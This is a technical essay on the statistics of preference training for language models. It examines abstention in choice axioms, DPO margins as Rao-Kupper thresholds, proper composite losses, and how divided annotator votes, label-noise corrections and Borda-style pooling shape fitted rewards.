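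Comparing two chains shows that this violates monotonicity at q = 1/2. The steps in the first chain are at least as large as those in the second, but the gap between the first chain's ends is smaller.

| Chain | First step | Second step | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| L(a,c), b, c | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.596 |
| L(a,b), L(b,a), L(c,b) | 0.500 | 0.598 | 0.598 |

The same two chains violate the condition at every other value of q between 0 and 1, so requiring monotonicity to hold only once does not help. The conflict disappears only if people choose a over c with probability exactly 0.7. In general, two equal steps of 1/2 + s must combine to 1/2 + 2s, so the link function must be a straight line over that range. With steps of 0.6, the Bradley-Terry model predicts 0.692, which no realistic number of labels would distinguish from 0.7. With steps of 0.8, it predicts 0.94, but the rule would require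 a probability of 1.1, so it rules out any three responses spaced that way.

### Which condition to weaken

The most obvious fix is to require self-comparability only for single responses. Then p(a,a) = 1/2 implies F(0) = 1/2, so people never abstain between responses of equal utility, but the requirement no longer rules out abstention between responses whose utilities differ.

This version still restricts the data heavily. If u(a) exceeds u(b), then F(u(a) - u(b)) exceeds 1/2, so the better response must win more than half of all answers, counting abstentions. The twelve people's answers do not fit the model, because exactly half chose a, which would imply that u(a) equals u(b). Half would then also have to choose b, but only a third did.

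The repair also fails if the other two local conditions apply to lotteries. Suppose people choose a over c with probability 0.7 and c over b with probability 0.7, never abstaining in either comparison, but sometimes abstain between a and b. If a lottery gives a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9, they choose c over it with probability 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66. They therefore favour c over both the lottery and b, so the lottery and b are comparable by the second condition. Since the lottery sometimes gives a, the lemma implies that a and b are comparable too. The same argument rules out abstention in longer chains.

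Going further and restricting all the conditions to single responses would allow abstention, but the representation would no longer follow. In the last example, suppose people choose a over b with probability 0.6, choose b over a with probability 0.1 and abstain otherwise. All the conditions on single responses hold. The gap from a to b is the sum of two equal gaps, each with a choice probability of 0.7, so F would have to exceed 0.7 for that gap, but the actual probability is 0.6. Most of the conditions constrain only comparable pairs, so they cannot guarantee a formula for pairs on which people abstain. The appendix nevertheless states its result for all responses.

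The averaging formula is the better assumption to weaken. Solvability holds if the probability of choosing L(a,b) over c changes continuously as q goes from 0 to 1, because it then passes through every value between p(b,c) and p(a,c). With continuity in place of averaging, a person can choose between two copies of a lottery without abstaining and still abstain between the responses in it. The Bradley-Terry model also becomes possible again, for instance with the annotator who values lotteries at their expected utility.

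With this repair, developers could no longer cite their random draws of pairs as the justification, because continuity is an assumption about people who see the lottery itself. They would have to ask annotators to judge lotteries over texts, or trust that annotators would do so in an orderly way. Monotonicity would also have to cover lotteries with different odds.

Monotonicity needs one more change, because as written it also applies to chains that run from worse to better. In the example with a, b and c, the chain from b through c to a has two steps of 0.3, so the condition makes b and a comparable, however far apart they are. Restricting the condition to steps of at least 0.5 prevents this. The restricted condition still applies to any three responses that are all comparable with each other, because they can be ordered so that the person favours the first over the second and the second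 over the third, and both steps are then at least 0.5.

With these changes, the conditions allow a coherent kind of abstention. A person could always choose when the options' utilities differ by no more than some amount, and sometimes abstain when they differ by more. Annotators probably don't behave like this, because a large gap in utility usually makes a choice easier, as it did in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment. Abstaining at large gaps but not small ones makes sense only if responses that differ greatly in quality also tend to differ in ways that make them hard to compare.

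### A margin as a threshold

Zhou and colleagues apply their theory to margins, which some variants of DPO add to the loss. If z is the gap in favour of the winning response, a margin γ changes the loss for a label from -ln σ(z) to

-ln σ(z - γ).

The winner must then lead by γ before the loss falls to the level that ordinary DPO reaches at a gap of zero. Zhou and colleagues trace the idea to SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, and find that nobody had formally justified it. They do so by showing that adding a constant to one of the two parts of a proper loss keeps the loss proper and shifts the gap. They conclude that a margin is consistent with their choice model as long as γ is nonnegative, which was true in all the papers they found.

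Read as the negative logarithm of a choice probability, the loss implies

p(a,b) = σ(z - γ) = 1/(1 + exp(γ) exp(-z)).

This is the Rao-Kupper formula with θ = exp(γ), so the margin γ acts as a threshold on the perceived utility gap. The two choice probabilities sum to at most 1 exactly when γ ≥ 0, and the remainder is the probability of abstaining. At equal utility, that probability is (exp(γ) - 1)/(exp(γ) + 1), which is 46% for a margin of 1.

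The margin therefore has the form given by the theorem but violates the theorem's conditions. The first condition requires F(0) = 1/2, whereas a margin gives F(0) = 1/(1 + exp(γ)), which is 1/2 only if γ = 0. With a margin of 1, a person who sees the same response twice picks each copy 27% of the time. The third condition also fails, because with any positive margin people have some chance of abstaining on any given pair. No two options are then comparable, so no chain can connect a response to one that it beats more than half the time. The theorem shows that the conditions imply the formula, but Zhou and colleagues in effect use the converse when they treat F(z) + F(-z) ≤ 1 as sufficient.

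This matters more for the axioms than for the margin. It is sensible to decline to choose between two copies of the same text, and Rao and Kupper's model accounts for this without any axioms about lotteries.

Adding a margin to the loss does not correct for missing abstentions. Chen and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper loss, which is the same as the loss with a margin when there is a clear win. But they also trained on ties, whose loss pulls the gap toward zero. SimPO and similar methods train only on pairs with a winner and a loser, so their loss implies that annotators could have abstained on every pair and never did.

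The ten labels that split six to four show the effect. With a margin of 1, the loss is

-0.6 ln σ(z - 1) - 0.4 ln σ(-z - 1),

which is lowest at a gap of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for ordinary DPO. Suppose instead that the annotators did follow the Rao-Kupper model with θ = exp(1), and that the developer deleted their abstentions. Deletion makes votes more lopsided, so the gap behind a 60/40 split is then only 0.28. The margin moves the estimate away from that value. It may still improve a language model for other reasons, for instance by separating good responses more firmly from bad ones, but an abstention threshold is not a reason to use it on data without abstentions.

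Zhou and colleagues also compare the margin to a home advantage in sport. The comparison is loose, because a margin lowers both sides' chances of winning, while playing at home raises one side's chance by as much as it lowers the other's.

### Local incomparability or an outside option

Economists usually model "no choice" as an outside option with its own utility. Zhou and colleagues reject this approach for preference training. They hold that an annotator who declines to choose between two responses is reporting that she cannot compare them, not that both fall short of some general standard. Their model needs no utility for a third alternative because the probability of abstaining is the remainder, 1 − p(a,b) − p(b,a).

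The paper offers no data on whether annotators' abstentions mean this. An annotator who rejects both sets of washing instructions for the wool sweater should choose one once the developer corrects the water temperature in both. In Zhou and colleagues' model, that correction would barely affect the abstention rate, because it barely changes the gap.

They also describe the outside option's utility as "global and intransitive". It is global in that the same standard applies to every pair. But in the logit with an outside option, it is a number on the same scale as the other utilities, so it cannot produce a cycle by itself.

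The axiomatic model improves on the standard Gumbel version of random utility by not requiring the two choice probabilities for each pair to sum to 1. The Rao-Kupper model already removes that requirement by adding a threshold to the same Gumbel noise.

The formula also handles incomparability poorly because it makes the abstention rate depend only on the utility gap. Suppose a short answer's utility is 0.2 higher than that of the same answer with a spelling mistake, and 0.2 higher than that of a long answer. An annotator who cannot weigh brevity against thoroughness will immediately choose the short answer over its misspelled version but may abstain when she compares it with the long one. The formula gives both pairs the same abstention rate. To represent this annotator, a model needs a measure of how different two responses are, such as the distance in moderate utility, in addition to the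 utility gap.

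## Whether the training loss needs a model of human choice

The DPO loss for training on preference labels is based on a model of human choice, because it is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry choice probability. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their main theorem that any strictly increasing loss function works with any choice model that meets their conditions, so developers "can completely forget the human choice part". The theorem is correct, but this conclusion does not follow from it, because training uses only one half of the loss that the theorem constructs.

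### Proper losses and links

Suppose a model predicts that annotators will choose a over b with probability q. Its loss is ℓ_a(q) if the label turns out to be for a, and ℓ_b(q) if it is for b. When the true choice probability is p, the expected loss is

p ℓ_a(q) + (1 - p) ℓ_b(q).

A loss is proper if, for every true probability p, the prediction q = p minimises the expected loss. It is strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well. The log loss, with parts -ln q and -ln(1 - q), is strictly proper, and so is the squared loss, with parts (1 - q)² and q². The absolute loss, with parts 1 - q and q, is not proper. Its expected value is linear in q, so the best prediction is q = 1 whenever p is above one half.

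In a proper loss, each part determines the other up to a constant. The derivative of the expected loss must be zero at q = p, which gives

ℓ_a′(q) = -((1 - q)/q) ℓ_b′(q).

A reward model produces a utility gap z, which a link function F has to convert into a probability q = F(z). Substituting this into the loss gives a composite loss with parts ℓ_a(F(z)) and ℓ_b(F(z)). With the log loss and the logistic link, these parts are -ln σ(z) and -ln σ(-z), the standard loss for preference labels.

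In *Composite Binary Losses*, Reid and Williamson (2009) describe every proper composite loss by its link (their term for the inverse of F) and a weight function w(q) = ℓ_b′(q)/q. The expected loss changes with q at the rate (q - p) w(q), so the weight determines how much an error matters at each predicted probability. The weight is constant for the squared loss. For the log loss it is 1/(q(1 - q)), which penalizes errors near 0 and 1 especially heavily.

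### One half of a proper loss

In DPO and many of its variants, each label contributes ψ(-z), where z is now the gap in favour of the winning response and ψ is an increasing function. DPO uses ψ(t) = ln(1 + exp(t)). Zhou and colleagues prove that for any strictly increasing ψ and any strictly increasing F with values between 0 and 1, there is a strictly proper loss with

ψ(z) = ℓ_b(F(z)).

The proof in their appendix takes ℓ_b from this equation and then constructs the matching ℓ_a, whose derivative satisfies the formula above. The construction only requires that ℓ_b increase with q, which it always does because ψ and F are both increasing.

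So every increasing function is half of some proper loss. But properness depends on both halves, and training never uses the ℓ_a from the proof. If z is the gap in favour of a, a label for b contributes ψ(z), as in the theorem, but a label for a contributes ψ(-z), which usually differs from ℓ_a(F(z)).

For example, if ψ = σ and F = σ, then ℓ_b(q) = q, and the matching loss for a label for a is ℓ_a(q) = q - ln q. The expected loss is then q - p ln q, which is lowest at q = p, as the theorem states. But in training, a label for a contributes σ(-z) = 1 - q instead. Together with ℓ_b(q) = q, this gives the absolute loss, so a six-to-four vote for a pushes q to 1 and the gap z to infinity.

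### How the loss converts votes into gaps

The same check works for any differentiable ψ, although Zhou and colleagues do not carry it out. Suppose a share p of the labels on a pair favours a, the rest favour b, and the model can give the pair any gap z. The expected loss is

p ψ(-z) + (1 - p) ψ(z),

and setting its derivative to zero gives

p/(1 - p) = ψ′(z)/ψ′(-z).

The link F does not appear in this equation, so ψ alone determines which gap a given vote produces, whatever choice model the developer assumes. If the right-hand side rises with z, the loss has its own link function, ψ′(z)/(ψ′(z) + ψ′(-z)). Reid and Williamson had already derived this formula for losses that depend only on the gap in favour of the observed answer. They point out that interpreting the scores through any other link would be inconsistent.

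For the logistic loss, the ratio is exp(z), so p = σ(z). For the exponential loss, it is exp(2z), so p = σ(2z). The table shows the gaps that several losses produce from majorities of 60% and 90%.

| Loss per label | p at the minimum | Gap at 60% | Gap at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + exp(-z)), logistic | σ(z) | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| exp(-z), exponential | σ(2z) | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| (1 - z)², squared gap | (1 + z)/2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
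| σ(-z)² | σ(z) | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| σ(-z) | no finite gap | infinite | infinite |

Switching from the logistic to the exponential loss halves every gap, which has the same effect on these pairs as doubling β in DPO, so developers who tune β by trial and error would hardly notice. The squared loss also changes the relative sizes of the gaps. Under it, a 90% majority produces four times the gap of a 60% majority, compared with 5.4 times under the logistic loss.

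The theorem excludes the squared gap because this loss rises again once z exceeds 1. IPO, a variant of DPO, uses a rescaled form of it. Yet every choice probability can be recovered from the squared gap through a linear link. The theorem allows σ(-z), which cannot be used to tell a narrow majority from a wide one.

The calculation assumes that each pair can have its own gap. In practice, pairs share parameters and most have only one label, so the fitted gaps are compromises. A different loss leads to a different compromise, so the choice of link still matters.

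Swapping a and b in the formula turns p into 1 - p, so the two choice probabilities implied by ψ always sum to 1. Such a loss, which uses only winners and losers, therefore cannot represent abstention, even if the F in the theorem allows it.

### Deriving the loss from a choice model

A developer who assumes a choice model can use the same equation to find a suitable loss. If people follow a strong utility model with link F and the developer deletes any abstentions, the remaining votes divide in the ratio F(z) to F(-z). A loss with ψ′ = F reproduces this ratio. The logistic link gives the ordinary logistic loss.

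For the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of ln θ, the result is

-ln σ(z + ln θ).

This is the logistic loss with a margin of -ln θ, which has the opposite sign to the margin in SimPO. With θ = e, it recovers the correct gap of 0.28 from a 60/40 split.

After settling on a choice model, the developer can still choose the loss's weight function, because several losses can share a link and differ only in their weights. For example, the logistic loss and σ(-z)² both recover Bradley-Terry probabilities. If one set of rewards fits all the choice probabilities, both losses lead to it, given enough labels and successful optimisation. If no set fits, the two losses distribute the errors differently.

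### Non-convex losses

Zhou and colleagues also take the theorem to show that preference training does not need a convex loss, one whose slope never decreases as the gap grows. That is correct, but it does not depend on their theorem, because properness and convexity are separate requirements. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) restates Reid and Williamson's condition for a strictly proper composite loss to be convex. With G for the inverse of F, it is

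-1/q ≤ w′(q)/w(q) - G″(q)/G′(q) ≤ 1/(1 - q).

The loss σ(-z)² combines the squared loss with the logistic link. It is proper, but it is not convex because the convexity condition holds only when the predicted probability q is between 1/3 and 2/3.

A non-convex loss can reduce the influence of mistaken labels. Reid and Williamson prove that no convex proper loss is robust to misclassification noise. Suppose the model scores the labelled winner 5 points below the loser, and let z be the winner's score minus the loser's. The gradient with respect to z then has magnitude 0.99 under the logistic loss, but only 0.01 under σ(-z)². But correct labels have just as little influence when the model is confidently wrong, so training may take a long time to correct the error.

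Zhou and colleagues tried a different non-convex loss in a small experiment. It equals exp(-z) for z ≥ ln(2/a) and a - (a²/4) exp(z) for smaller z, so no label can add more than a to the loss. They trained the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 for 200 steps of eight pairs each. A Gemini model then compared its answers with those of a model trained with the exponential loss. The last column follows from the equation for p/(1 - p).

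| a | Win rate against exponential loss | Largest majority with a finite gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.6% | 96% |
| 6 | 54.5% | 90% |
| 3 | 53.0% | 69% |

The loss produces the same gap as the exponential loss below the limit in the last column, but above that limit the best gap is infinite. With a = 3, a seven-to-three vote therefore has the same optimum as a unanimous vote. Training for 200 steps would not produce an infinite gap, but longer training would push the gap higher.

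The win rates are averages over two runs, and Zhou and colleagues say that the experiment does not support firm conclusions. They compared the new loss with the exponential loss, not with DPO's logistic loss. The win rates also appear considerably noisy, because the value of a that brings the new loss closest to the exponential loss, a = 10, gives the win rate furthest from 50%. With a = 10, the two losses are identical for all gaps above -1.61.

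### When only the order of rewards matters

Another way to avoid the question of links is to require only that the reward model rank responses correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs only this property, which they call order consistency. It is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Squaring a set of positive rewards, or applying any other strictly increasing function, does not change which response is selected.

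Their argument still assumes that an annotator's label agrees with the true order with probability ξ(d), where d is the size of the true reward gap and ξ rises from one half toward 1. This is a strong utility model with an unspecified link function. It implies that all pairs with the same gap are equally easy to judge, which was false when people compared rectangles by area.

Sun and colleagues prove that a model must agree closely with the true order if it agrees closely enough with the labels. Their bound requires the model to match more than 85% of labels. No model can match fresh labels more often than the true order does, so the bound applies only if annotators follow that order more than 85% of the time. The repeated judgments in the memory study correspond to a rate of roughly 80%, below that threshold.

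One proposed alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. This reward reflects how often a response beats a typical opponent, so it will undervalue good responses that were mostly compared with other good ones.

They compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs with six base models. They used existing reward models with added noise in place of annotators, and selected the best of 500 responses with each newly trained reward model. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, but did worse when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

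The simulated labels followed a logistic link, so the Bradley-Terry model was correct for these data. The classifiers' advantage must have come from how well each method learned from noisy labels, not from avoiding a false assumption about annotators. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the rewards within each prompt, so the experiment could not test whether the sizes of the rewards were right.

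### When the size of rewards matters

RLHF depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order, because its best policy weights each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards are 2, 1.2 and 0, and β = 1. The best policy produces them with probabilities of 63%, 28% and 9%. Squaring the rewards preserves their order but changes the probabilities to 91%, 7% and 2%.

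The size of the rewards can matter even without a penalty for divergence. With the original rewards, a policy that always writes the middle response has a higher average than one that writes the best and worst responses equally often (1.2 against 1). Squaring the rewards reverses this order (1.44 against 2). Such a reversal can change which policy training favours if training cannot make the best response certain, for instance because the same parameters serve many prompts.

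If a developer multiplies all rewards by the same number, multiplying β by that number cancels the effect, but no value of β can undo a transformation that stretches some gaps between rewards more than others. RLHF and DPO therefore need a link that gets the relative sizes of the gaps right as well as the order, while best-of-N sampling needs only the correct order.

### Keeping pairwise preferences without a reward

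A single reward per response cannot represent a majority cycle. Some methods therefore replace the reward with a function U(x,y), which is large when people tend to prefer response y to response x. Koriyama and Liang (2026) compare two of these methods in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*.

In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, two policies play a game. Each tries to write responses that people prefer to the other's, and pays a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The trained policy is the equilibrium of this game. Koriyama and Liang's own method instead revises responses repeatedly. From a current response x, it draws the next response y with probability proportional to

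π₀(y) exp(U(x,y)),

where π₀ is the reference policy. The outcome is the distribution that these revisions settle into.

If people follow the Bradley-Terry model and U is the log-odds of preferring y over x, then U(x,y) = r(y) - r(x). The term r(x) is the same for every next response, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The first revision therefore already gives the best RLHF policy for β = 1, and Nash learning leads to the same policy.

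The methods differ when majorities form a cycle. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, and the reference policy writes a half the time. With U as the log-odds and β = 1, the three approaches give these probabilities:

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Nash learning | 48% | 22% | 30% |
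| Repeated revision | 46% | 24% | 30% |

The Bradley-Terry rewards for this cycle are all equal, so the policy does not change. The other two methods train the policy to produce c more often because people prefer it to a, the most common response.

Koriyama and Liang measure how far U is from a sum of one term for each response. When this distance is small, the two methods nearly agree. The first step of each method approximates RLHF in which a response's reward is its average U against responses from the reference policy. The second step adds most of the correction for cycles, so they suggest two steps may be enough in practice. They also criticise Nash learning for preparing the policy for a worst-case opponent, which may be too pessimistic a goal for a language model.

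These methods still need a link function to get U from choice probabilities. Koriyama and Liang consider both the log-odds and p - 1/2. If the Bradley-Terry probabilities are 0.6 for a over b, 0.6 for b over c and 0.692 for a over c, the first two log-odds add up exactly to the third. With p - 1/2, the first two values add up to 0.2 but the third is 0.192, so labels that fit a single reward perfectly appear to depart from it slightly.

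A model without rewards also has to estimate more from the same labels. For four responses, it estimates six pairwise preferences instead of three independent reward gaps. If three responses are equally good and each pair has one label, the labels form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. A Bradley-Terry model cannot represent such a cycle, but a flexible pairwise model may learn it as if it were a real preference.

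## What a divided vote between annotators can mean

Training turns a 60/40 vote into a reward gap of 0.41, regardless of why the annotators disagreed. At least four explanations could account for the split, and a developer who knew which one applied would want a different reward in each case.

### Four explanations of a 60/40 vote

Suppose first that every annotator prefers response a by the same small utility gap z but sometimes misjudges it. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with p(a,b) = σ(z), so the fitted gap of 0.41 is correct.

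The division may instead come from slips of attention. Suppose an annotator records the opposite of her judgment on a share ε of her answers, regardless of the responses. Then

p(a,b) = (1 - ε) σ(z) + ε σ(-z).

If everyone firmly prefers a, σ(z) is nearly 1 and the vote share for a is about 1 - ε, where ε is the slip rate. A slip rate of 40% then produces the 60/40 vote. Random clicks are wrong half the time, so random clicking on 80% of the labels has the same effect.

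With two groups, a share w of annotators has the gap z₁ and the rest have the gap z₂, so

p(a,b) = w σ(z₁) + (1 - w) σ(z₂).

If both groups have firm and opposite preferences, the vote simply shows their sizes, and w is 0.6.

Annotators may also answer without having a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that standard training assumes that each person has a preference and that the task captures it, whereas people also produce labels when no preference lies behind them. The utilities then drop out of the formula. If a share h of answers follows a habit that favours a, such as picking the longer response, and the rest are coin tosses, then

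p(a,b) = h + (1 - h)/2 = (1 + h)/2.

A habit that decides one answer in five is enough for 60/40.

| Explanation | What produces 60/40 | Fitted gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared gap | z = 0.41 for everyone | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Slips | firm preference for a, 40% wrong answers | 0.41 | very large |
| Two groups | 60% firmly for a, 40% firmly for b | 0.41 | very large, with opposite signs |
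| No settled preference | habit decides 20% of answers | 0.41 | none |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, calculate what a divided vote leaves undetermined. They score an answer for a as 1, an answer for b as -1, and a "neither" answer, which the form did not allow, as 0. A 60/40 vote gives an average score of 0.2, which is all that anonymous forced choices can determine. The share of hidden "neither" answers, α, can be anything from 0 to 0.8. The variance between annotators' expected scores can be anything from 0, when all of them are equally unsure, to 0.96 - α. When α = 0, the maximum variance means that 60% of annotators always choose a and 40% always choose b.

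This calculation favors forced choice because it assumes that people without an answer pick either option with equal probability. Even so, a developer cannot determine from the labels whether to average out the disagreement, serve the groups separately or ask further questions. Asking the same annotators again and allowing them to abstain would provide the missing information.

Votes on other pairs can also help detect slips. If annotators slip on 10% of all votes, even a blank response should get about 10% of the votes against a good one. If they only misjudge small differences between responses, votes on such easy pairs should be nearly unanimous.

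### A unanimous preference with slips

If everyone firmly prefers response a to response b but the slip rate is 10%, the vote is 90/10 and the Bradley-Terry model gives a utility gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. The gap is the same whether b contains a typing error that everyone notices or instructions that would injure the user. Once the difference between two responses is large enough for everyone to firmly prefer one, the fitted gap measures the slip rate instead of that difference.

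Slips also shrink the measured gaps below that ceiling. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model apart from a 10% slip rate, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.78, a gap of 2 as 1.42 and a gap of 4 as 2.05.

The compressed gaps are not additive. Suppose everyone firmly prefers a to b and b to c, so the votes on all three pairs split 90/10. Gaps of 2.2 between a and b and between b and c would imply a gap of 4.4 between a and c, which predicts a 98.8% vote for a over c instead of 90%. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best fit sets the two smaller gaps to 1.63, which predicts votes of 84%, 84% and 96%. The fit ranks the three options correctly, but its gap between a and b depends on the votes involving c, although nobody's opinion of a or b involves c.

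### Two groups with opposite preferences

Suppose there are no slips and half the annotators have a gap of 2 in favour of a, while the other half have a gap of -1. The first group chooses a 88.1% of the time and the second 26.9%. The pooled vote is 57.5% to 42.5%, which gives a fitted gap of 0.30, lower than the average gap of 0.5.

The difference arises because the logistic function flattens as gaps grow. The first group's preference is twice as strong as the second's, but it moves that group's vote only 1.65 times as far from an even split. If every annotator's preference doubled in strength, the average gap would rise to 1, but the pooled vote would fall to 55.1% and the fitted gap to 0.20.

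The fitted gap can even have the wrong sign. If 40% of annotators have a gap of 6 and 60% have a gap of -2, the average gap is 1.2 in favour of a, but a gets only 47% of the votes, so the fitted gap is -0.12.

Collecting more anonymous votes cannot solve this problem. A population in which everyone has a gap of 0.30 produces the same 57.5% as the two groups with gaps of 2 and -1, so the average gap cannot be determined from the votes alone. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the average could be recovered only if the link function were a straight line.

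A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can recover the average utility gap. The developer asks one person from each group about the same pair and keeps only the cases in which they agree. Both choose a with probability 0.881 × 0.269 = 0.237, and both choose b with probability 0.119 × 0.731 = 0.087. The ratio of these probabilities is e, so the log-odds are 1. This is the sum of the two groups' gaps, and half of it is their average, 0.5. The method works for any number of groups because independent probabilities multiply, so their log-odds add.

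Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, build a version of DPO on this calculation. It would waste the 68% of pairs on which the two groups above disagree. They prove that, with more than three groups, every loss in a broad class must ignore all pairs on which the groups disagree if it is to recover the average.

The researchers tested the idea with Llama-3-8B and three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. Training on agreed labels raised the reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. They redrew the three answers until all three matched, so these figures don't account for the extra labels that were collected and discarded.

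Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards gives a ranking that does not depend on arbitrary features of the rewards. But the average may not be the right target, because Bradley-Terry gaps measure how consistently a person chooses. A careful reader therefore has larger gaps, and more weight in the average, than a hasty reader who cares just as much.

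### Losses that allow for slips

Machine-learning engineers often allow for mistaken labels by changing the loss. Label smoothing treats each label as if a share ε of it favoured the other response. If z is the gap in favour of the recorded winner, the loss is

-(1 - ε) ln σ(z) - ε ln σ(-z).

A noise-corrected loss instead puts the slip model into the choice probability and takes the negative logarithm:

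-ln[(1 - ε) σ(z) + ε σ(-z)].

Here z now stands for the gap in favour of a. If a share p of the labels favours a, the smoothed loss has its minimum at σ(z) = ε + (1 - 2ε)p. The corrected loss has its minimum at σ(z) = (p - ε)/(1 - 2ε), as long as p is between ε and 1 - ε. The table shows the gaps for ε = 0.1.

| Vote for a | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Noise-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
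| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | infinite |
| 100% | infinite | 2.20 | infinite |

Both methods are meant to handle annotators' slips, but they move the gap in opposite directions. The corrected loss undoes the compression that slips cause, so it treats a 90/10 vote as a unanimous preference. Smoothing compresses the gap a second time.

Smoothing makes more sense with a single label per pair. If annotators have firm preferences and slip 10% of the time, the recorded winner has a 0.9 probability of being the response the annotator preferred, and smoothing sets σ(z) to 0.9. With ten labels, nine of them for a, σ(z) no longer matches the probability that a is the preferred response. If all annotators share one firm preference, and both responses were equally likely to be the preferred one before labeling, the odds in favor of a are 9⁸ to one, or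 about 43 million to one, but smoothing sets σ(z) to only 0.82.

Like the non-convex loss σ(-z)², the corrected loss gives little weight to labels that are improbable under the model, in effect treating them as mistakes. If the model scores the recorded winner 5 points below the loser, the gradient with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of only 0.05.

This is a serious flaw when the label is a sincere minority opinion. If 90% of annotators firmly prefer a and 10% firmly prefer b, the votes are the same as in the slip example. The corrected loss again gives an infinite gap, and the best policy never writes the response that a tenth of people want. The correction always enlarges the estimated gap in the majority's favor. In the example where the average gap was 1.2 but the fitted gap was -0.12, it moves the estimate to -0.15, further from the average. Smoothing moves it to -0.09, which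 is closer to zero but still has the wrong sign.

Both methods also apply one slip rate to every pair, but differences of taste probably affect some pairs much more than others. A developer who estimates ε from how often annotators contradict the majority will count every minority opinion as a mistake. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) still describes annotators' different tastes, such as for detailed explanations or strict refusals, as noise in the training data.

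*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent annotations as errors, filters them out, and models the remaining disagreement. But it defines disagreement as annotators giving the better response the same rating and differing over whether the worse one is "normal" or "bad". This definition doesn't cover an annotator who sincerely prefers the other response.

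### What a pooled reward estimates

When no set of rewards fits all the votes, Bradley-Terry training produces a compromise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that this compromise minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. The fitted rewards therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

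For the ranking of responses, the compromise has a simple description. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a distribution D, collects unlimited labels and lets every response have its own reward. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for each response a,

Σ D(x) σ(r(a) - r(x)) = Σ D(x) p(a,x),

with both sums over all responses x. The right-hand side is the probability that a beats a randomly drawn opponent, called its Borda score after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(a), and the function is the same for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied the result to RLHF.

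*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequences with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins 7 of the pairwise comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives red a reward 0.31 higher than blue's and predicts that red will beat blue 58% of the time, but red beats blue only 40% of the time. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of red against blue by about 21.

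The result also depends on how often green appears. If the developer draws red and blue equally often, red has the higher Borda score only when green makes up more than a fifth of the responses. Below that, blue has the higher score, even though everyone's preferences are unchanged. In language-model training, the share of green might depend on how many paraphrases of the same answer the model generates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but it requires a measure of how similar two texts are.

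Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys of American opinion. They estimated how much each group of respondents favoured each answer, then varied how often each answer appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change in 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer could change in 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. These rankings come from fitted rewards for a few groups, so the 20% only roughly indicates how often sampling would matter for real preference labels.

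### The social-choice objection

If annotators genuinely disagree, fitting a pooled reward combines their preferences under a voting rule that nobody chose. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, shows that every rule has drawbacks. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied two of its theorems to RLHF. Kenneth Arrow's theorem covers rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. No such rule can at once handle every combination of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair by people's views of that pair alone, and avoid making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen's theorem shows that a rule that handles all preferences and respects unanimity cannot also give each of two people the final say over even one pair of options.

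Borda scores violate the condition about pairs, so the order of red and blue depends on green. They may also favour bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that language models may seem like "the safe average" partly because of this rule, not only because of safety training.

In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of readers strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium-length ones. Medium-length summaries have the lowest average reward, 0.33 below the others, but the highest Borda score. The pooled reward from the Bradley-Terry model is only 0.013 higher for them than for the others. With β = 0.1, training on the average reward would reduce the odds of a medium-length summary against a short one by a factor of 28, whereas training on the pooled reward raises them by 14%.

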